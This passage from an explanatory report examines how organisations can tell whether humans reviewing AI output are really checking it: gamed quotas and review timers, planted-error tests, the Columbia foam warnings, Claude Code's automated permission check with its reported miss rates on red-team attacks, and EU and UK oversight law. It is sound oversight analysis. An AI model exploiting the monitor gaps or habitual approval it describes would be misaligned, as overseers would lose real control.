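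A quota also causes problems when everyone is honest. If the AI improved until only 5% of drafts were wrong, perfect reviewers would correct 60 a day and then have to make another 60 needless changes to meet the quota.

A minimum review time has a similar weakness. If the software requires 90 seconds for a simple claim, a reviewer can open five at once, wait 90 seconds and approve them all. Each record shows a 90-second review, but the reviewer spent an average of at most 18 seconds on each claim.

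| Target | Easy way to meet it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Override 10% of drafts | Change the wording | An audit of what the overrides changed |
| Spend 90 seconds on each draft | Keep several drafts open at once | Recorded hours that exceed the hours worked |
| Report fewer workarounds | Stop reporting them | An independent count from the software's records |
| Catch 80% of planted errors | Reject more drafts, or learn what fakes look like | A rising false override rate, or a worse result in audits |
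| Keep errors in approved drafts below 2% | Persuade the auditor to be lenient | A second assessor who rechecks part of the sample |

Planted errors and random audits resist manipulation best. Reviewers don't know which drafts contain a planted error or which ones an assessor will recheck, so they usually have to check every draft properly to score well. Managers have more room to cheat because they could plant easier errors or choose a friendly assessor, so someone outside the claims department should select the errors and draw the sample.

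These two measures also help show when people are gaming the weaker ones. If the override rate jumps to 10% in the week after managers set the quota but the audit results stay the same, reviewers are probably making trivial edits.

### The foam strikes before Columbia

Managers can also discount an accurate warning. The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. At launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which images exist.

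NASA classed most major losses as in-flight anomalies, which meant that somebody had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Over 20 years, managers accepted weaker and weaker grounds for going ahead:

- In 1983 foam came off the left bipod ramp, near the point where the tank joins the shuttle. Managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the shuttle's tiles, although the records mention no correction to the foam.
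- In March 1992 a shuttle flew for the first time while a foam anomaly was still open.
- Later that year, after another bipod loss, one NASA office called the damage an accepted risk, while another said that foam loss was not a safety issue.
- In October 2002 bipod foam hit one of the booster rockets. Photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, but managers assigned an "action" instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight.

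The case presented on a slide at the review before the next launch was that foam had not seriously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights, including three with known bipod losses. This record was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk of serious damage was 2.7% per flight. For the three bipod losses alone, the exact calculation that the rule approximates gives an upper limit of 63% per loss.

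NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would lose no foam from that area. The estimate omitted three known losses and did not account for the flights without usable images. NASA's photographs from before Columbia's last flight showed six losses in 71 flights, although nobody had noticed two of them. At that rate, the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's, had a 16% chance of at least one loss. The safety office's figure implied 2%.

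NASA's shuttle managers were also under pressure to launch part of the International Space Station by February 2004. The White House had made further expansion of the station conditional on NASA's performance, and any delay to a shuttle flight could make them miss that date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the shuttle programme was "operating too close to too many margins".

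The investigators called the October strike a "strong signal" in hindsight. Foam came off on most flights and nearly all of them landed safely, so foam loss was a poor predictor of which flight would fail. The investigators did check for misleading patterns. Five of the seven known bipod losses occurred on Columbia, but this apparent trend, which NASA seemed to have missed, probably reflected uneven camera coverage. Cameras had photographed the area on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions and only 14 of Discovery's 30. Managers had reason to act even if they couldn't predict the accident, because the foam loss violated a design requirement and they had no engineering analysis to show that this was safe.

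An organisation can look for the same process in its own alarms by recording how managers close each one. If the insurer compensates the affected claimants and closes the alarm without finding out why reviewers missed the errors, it has dealt with the damage but not the cause. It would also be a warning if managers closed a growing share of alarms as "known issues" or left a growing share open past their deadline.

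### Opposite responses to habitual approval

People can also agree that an indicator shows a problem but disagree about how to respond. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, and Anthropic and its critics both worry that many do so by habit. Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default for most users, while its critics want to restore human attention.

Anthropic argues that prompts require people to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, whereas software does not tire. In its experiment with planted dangerous commands, the automated check's block rate did not change with session length, while the testers' rate fell as sessions went on. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only six that the check allowed, so adding human review would have raised the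 share of commands blocked by just 0.6 percentage points.

Anthropic acknowledges that the check can fail. The check at first missed 12% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute habitual approval to a badly designed job. They want developers to interrupt users at a few well-chosen points and help them understand what the agent is doing, and employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. The paper draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the observation that people get less practice as a machine does more, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. The same problem arises in Claude Code's auto mode, which returns to manual approval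 if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge an unusual situation after hours or weeks without practice.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from AI tools relied on the tools more over time and then missed even obvious errors. He wants government agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after using AI tools repeatedly.

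Anthropic's experiment can't settle the dispute, because it compared the check only with ordinary prompts. A more informative prompt raised the catch rate considerably in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, so better prompts might narrow the gap. The commands planted in Anthropic's experiment were also clearly dangerous, and people may contribute more when the harm depends on something only they know, such as that a customer still needs an old file.

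A better trial would randomly assign developers, working on their own projects, to one of four arrangements: ordinary prompts, a few carefully designed prompts, the automated check, or the check plus prompts for high-stakes actions. After several months, researchers would plant both obvious and subtle dangerous commands, then count how many each arrangement stopped and how much legitimate work it blocked. If people still caught almost nothing that the check missed, Anthropic's case would be strong. If the carefully designed prompts kept the catch rate high for months, or if users of the check performed much worse once control returned to them, the case for restoring attention would be stronger. The trial could also favour the combined arrangement, which is close to Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes.

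### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act (2024) has three articles that bear on human checking of the AI systems it classes as high-risk:

- Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor how the system operates and keep its logs for at least six months.
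- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life.

None of these articles requires an organisation to measure its catch rate, override rate or review time, or sets a threshold for them. The most specific rule is in Article 14, which generally requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. This rule sets the number of checkers but no standard for how well they check. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

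*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but does not mention claims, so the claims office may fall outside these rules.

In the UK, more depends on the quality of the review, because a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament adopted this wording in 2025. It appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, and the UK GDPR, the general data protection law, uses the same test. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them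 about it, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says in *What is ADM?* (2026) that an insurer makes an automated decision when it bases a driver's premium on an automated risk score without meaningful human involvement. Refusing a large claim could well count too. Drift could therefore change a decision's legal status. If reviewers stopped reading drafts, the insurer might be making automated decisions without the required safeguards, even though its procedures still described a human review.

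British law does not specify how much checking is enough. The legislation names one factor to consider, which is how far the decision relies on profiling, and the ICO's explanation of when the rules apply gives no minimum review time or override rate. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

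The ICO came closer to asking for an indicator in a 2019 blog post. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that the ICO wanted regular risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. This is a sensible use of the acceptance rate, because a high rate is only a reason for managers to look for other evidence. But the post was not legally binding and did not define "routinely". Regulators have therefore not set a threshold, and neither have the AI developers that publish oversight figures.

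Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that people the regulator consulted said a key challenge was showing that human involvement was more than a token. Results from tests with planted errors could help to show this.

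### The privacy of reviewers

Records of review times and test results are also employees' personal data. Data protection law in the UK and EU requires an employer to have a lawful basis for collecting such data, to tell staff about it and to collect no more than it needs. The insurer can meet the duty to tell staff with a general notice that it plants errors.

Using the results to judge individuals brings further obligations. The UK GDPR defines profiling to include automated analysis of a person's performance at work. If software cut a reviewer's bonus for a low catch rate without a manager looking at the case, the rules on automated decisions could protect the reviewer as well as the claimant. The EU's list of high-risk AI uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, so an insurer that used AI to score its reviewers' attention could take on duties that it doesn't have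 for its claims work.

Individual scores are also unreliable. Suppose each of the ten reviewers sees one planted error a week, or 13 a quarter, and all have a true catch rate of 80%. There is a 65% chance that at least one reviewer will catch eight or fewer of the 13 through bad luck. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer would probably be punishing someone for bad luck rather than poor reviewing.

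Team totals are less intrusive than individual results, and a CUSUM chart of team totals detects a shared decline much sooner than separate charts for each reviewer. The insurer could therefore delete reviewers' names soon after each test and keep them only where it had a specific concern, such as hundreds of approvals with identical timestamps. This would also make it harder for managers to turn the results into personal targets.
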